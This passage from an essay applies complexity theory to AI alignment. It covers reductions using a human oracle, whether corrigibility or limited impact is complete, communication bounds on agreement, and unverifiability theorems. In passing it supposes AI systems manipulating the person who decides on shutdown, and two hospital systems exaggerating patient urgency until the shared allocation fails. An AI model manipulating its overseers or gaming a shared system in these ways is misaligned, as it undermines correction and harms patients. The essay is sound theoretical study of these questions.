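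The rules also exclude a different reduction that asks the surgeon nothing. Suppose her weight w is 3 and this number is built into the reduction. The reduction works out that B has the higher score and passes an odd number to an even-number tester. It is quick and gives the right answer for her, and it exists mathematically even if nobody knows her weight. A ban on consulting H would therefore not be enough, because the reduction could already contain the values.

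That is why the definition requires one T that works for every H in ℋ. If ℋ also contains a surgeon whose weight is 1, the built-in 3 gives the wrong answer for her, since she would choose A. No other number would work for both surgeons. An even-number tester gives the same answers whoever H is, so a reduction that uses it must give the same answer for both surgeons, even though they accept different patients. In general, a problem whose solution is the same for every H cannot be complete if two members of ℋ disagree about the only acceptable answer to some question in C.

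### A complete problem for almost nothing

Under these rules, a complete problem is easy to find. One such problem, K, takes a program M, an input x and a string of t zeros, and asks whether M accepts x within t steps when H answers its queries. The promise is that M queries H only on stable questions and gives the same output whichever acceptable answers H returns. The discussion here is limited to yes-or-no problems, such as whether A should get the kidney.

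1. K belongs to C. A machine that may consult H can run M for t steps and report what happens. The string of zeros makes the input at least t characters long, so t steps take only polynomial time.
2. Every yes-or-no problem P in C reduces to K. Some program M solves P with H's help within p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. Given x, the reduction writes down M, x and p(n) zeros, and passes them to a solver for K. It never consults H, and it writes the same thing for every H.

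Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) used this argument in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* to prove the same result for every oracle and for a larger class, NP with a proof-checker that may consult the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a version of that class in their work on prover-estimator debate, with human judgement as the oracle. Baker and colleagues also explain why the time limit is needed. Without it, every problem in the class would still reduce to K, but K might not belong to the class, because no single polynomial limits the running time of all the programs.

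If H's answers vary, K needs another promise. Suppose M asks the surgeon one question and accepts if she says "A", which she does with probability 0.6. Theorists usually require a randomized procedure to accept "yes" inputs with probability at least 2/3 and "no" inputs with probability at most 1/3, and 0.6 meets neither condition. Running the program repeatedly doesn't solve this in general, because another program might accept with probability one-millionth below 2/3, and detecting the shortfall would take hundreds of billions of runs. Bun describes the same difficulty for ordinary randomized computation, where the class BPP has no known complete problem. Promising that the probability is never between 1/3 and 2/3 makes a complete problem possible. Goldreich, in *On Promise Problems*, lists finding complete problems among the main uses of promises.

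Not every class is known to have a complete problem. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) presents 73 computer-checked completeness theorems across 14 classes, but none for the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes that starts with P and NP. A complete problem for the whole hierarchy would make all its levels above some point equal, which few theorists expect.

### Whether corrigibility or limited impact is complete

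Like the Turing test in Yampolskiy's proof, K is little more than the definition of its class written as a question. Theorists reduced the corresponding problem for NP to more natural ones by turning each step of a computation into logic gates. A step that consults the surgeon can't be turned into gates, so a reduction from K has to encode the question she is asked in the other problem.

If a problem R in C allows this for every stable question, R is complete. The reduction can run any program M and, whenever M queries H, send the disguised question to a solver for R instead. To prove that a natural problem in C is complete, it is therefore enough to show that a solver for it can be used to get H's answer to any stable question.

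One candidate is limited impact, the problem of getting a system to finish a task without serious side effects. Suppose a solver receives two plans and picks the one whose side effects matter less to H. The hospital gives it two plans for a kidney. In one, A gets the kidney, with the side effect that B goes without, and the other does the reverse. If H thinks it matters less when the patient with the weaker claim goes without, the solver's choice shows which patient should get the kidney. The choice between two patients therefore reduces to this version of limited impact. It is less clear how to restate other questions, such as whether an experiment has a serious flaw, as a choice between side effects.

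The result also depends on how we measure impact. If the measure is the number of objects a plan moves, the right answers are the same for every H, so the problem can't be complete. A more sophisticated measure, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, favours actions that preserve a system's ability to perform future tasks. Somebody still has to decide which future tasks count, and that decision could depend on H's values.

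Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, also has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version only requires the system to stop when someone presses a button. The system can do this without information about human values, so the narrow version isn't alignment-complete. The broad version also forbids the system to manipulate the person who decides whether to press the button. To comply, the system must distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which may depend on what that person values.

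Nobody has proved that corrigibility or limited impact is complete in this sense, and the formal results of 2025 and 2026 concern different questions. A proof that one of these properties is not complete might be better for safety, because engineers could then build that protection without first solving the rest of alignment.

### Agreement without an oracle

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi does without a human oracle and defines alignment as agreement among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M tasks. (M is a number here, not a procedure.) Task j has a finite set of possible states and an objective fⱼ, which gives each state a value from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state is the actual one. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every task and every pair of agents i and k,

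Pr(|agent i's expected value of fⱼ − agent k's expected value of fⱼ| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ.

This is ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, treats debate as the special case in which two agents must agree exactly.

The main lower bound states that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement requires the agents to exchange at least on the order of

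M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. With ten objectives, three agents and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 600 bits, apart from a constant factor. Doubling the objectives doubles it, and doubling the agents quadruples it. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, so better hardware can't remove it. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all of them.

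Agents with limited computing power do far worse. Nayebi's estimate for two of them, with a single task and very loose tolerances, exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Rare events can also cause difficulty. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event that occurs once in ten million cases, a method based on sampling may need roughly ten million samples before the first message.

The framework takes the objectives as given. In Nayebi's analysis of agents with limited computing power, each agent can evaluate fⱼ for any state, and the theory treats that ability as a black box. Suppose the surgeon gives each year of waiting a weight of 1 and the patients' representative gives it 3. If they make these two separate objectives, they can exchange messages about the medical facts and agree almost exactly on the value of each objective without deciding who gets the kidney. They could instead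 treat the correct weight as an unknown fact and exchange evidence about it, but that assumes a correct weight exists.

So the model has no human oracle, but someone still has to supply the values. It is better suited than the query definition to measuring how much communication it takes to reach agreement, but it doesn't determine whose objectives go on the list.

### Checking a standard that someone has supplied

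Some recent papers prove that problems described as alignment are complete for well-known complexity classes. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. For instance, one input on which a system does harm is enough to show that the system is unsafe.

Problems of this type are often hard because any logical formula can be turned into a system that does harm exactly when its input makes the formula true. The system is safe only if no input makes the formula true, so a method for checking safety would also decide whether a formula can never be true, which is a coNP-complete problem. The argument needs a test for harm, and Yao assumes one, a function that gives every output a harm score, with zero meaning safe. The same argument would work with a function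 that counted only harm to the rich.

Other results also assume that someone has already chosen what counts as aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of functions that a program may compute, with at least one function in the set and one outside it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes a function in the chosen set.

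*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who already knows the rules a program must obey, such as never opening a certain safe. One program tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who could certify it would have proved the conjecture. With a time limit, every such rule can be checked, but for some programs the check takes about as long as running them to the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle comes mainly from programs designed to cause it.

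These theorems matter to anyone who hopes to certify an AI system. In the hospital example, they concern whether a system always follows the rule with w = 3. They would hold equally for w = 1, so they can't measure how hard it is to learn the weight from the surgeon, which alignment-completeness was meant to capture.

### Whether alignment is a problem at all

A sceptic may think that no list of requirements can make the definition sound, because alignment isn't the kind of thing that has a solution. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to raising children, staying married and keeping peace between countries. Nobody expects a permanent solution to marriage, because the people involved keep changing and have to keep renegotiating. Großmann likewise argues that alignment is neither a property anyone can verify once and for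 all nor a training problem anyone can finish.

The comparison is fair, but an activity that never ends can still contain well-defined problems. A hospital never finishes scheduling its operating theatres, yet scheduling each week's operations is an ordinary computer science problem that some methods solve better than others. The definition above includes the date in H, so when the committee changes its rule in January, the system faces the same problem with a new H and can reuse a good method for learning from H. In a related reply, a commenter on the post argued that a system generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be a solution.

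"Solving" alignment also needn't mean solving it forever. Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* requires neither permanent safety nor the ability to build ever more powerful systems safely, and it doesn't assume that an AI system's motives must be perfect. Großmann accepts that engineers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The promise set, the distribution μ and the error rates are restrictions of this kind. They make the definition usable, but they also allow a system that satisfies it to fail on anything outside them.

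Großmann's objection about groups of systems is harder to answer. If P reduces to R and R reduces to a third problem, then P also reduces to the third problem, but aligned systems don't combine in this way. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and others of models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Organizations of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann notes that nobody had shown the individual models to be perfectly aligned.

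The same thing could happen with two hospitals that share a regional supply of kidneys. Suppose each has a system that faithfully follows its own surgeon's wish to do the best for the hospital's patients. Each system learns to describe its patients in the most urgent terms the rules allow, until every patient counts as urgent and the regional service can no longer tell who needs a kidney first. Both systems satisfy the definition, because neither surgeon's standard covers what the two systems do together.

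The regional service could set a standard for their joint behaviour, acting as H. Großmann would reply that this only moves the problem up a level, because the regions may compete in turn. That is true. Solving the problem for one H doesn't solve it for the next, because each level needs its own people, rule for combining their answers and set of questions on which those answers are stable.
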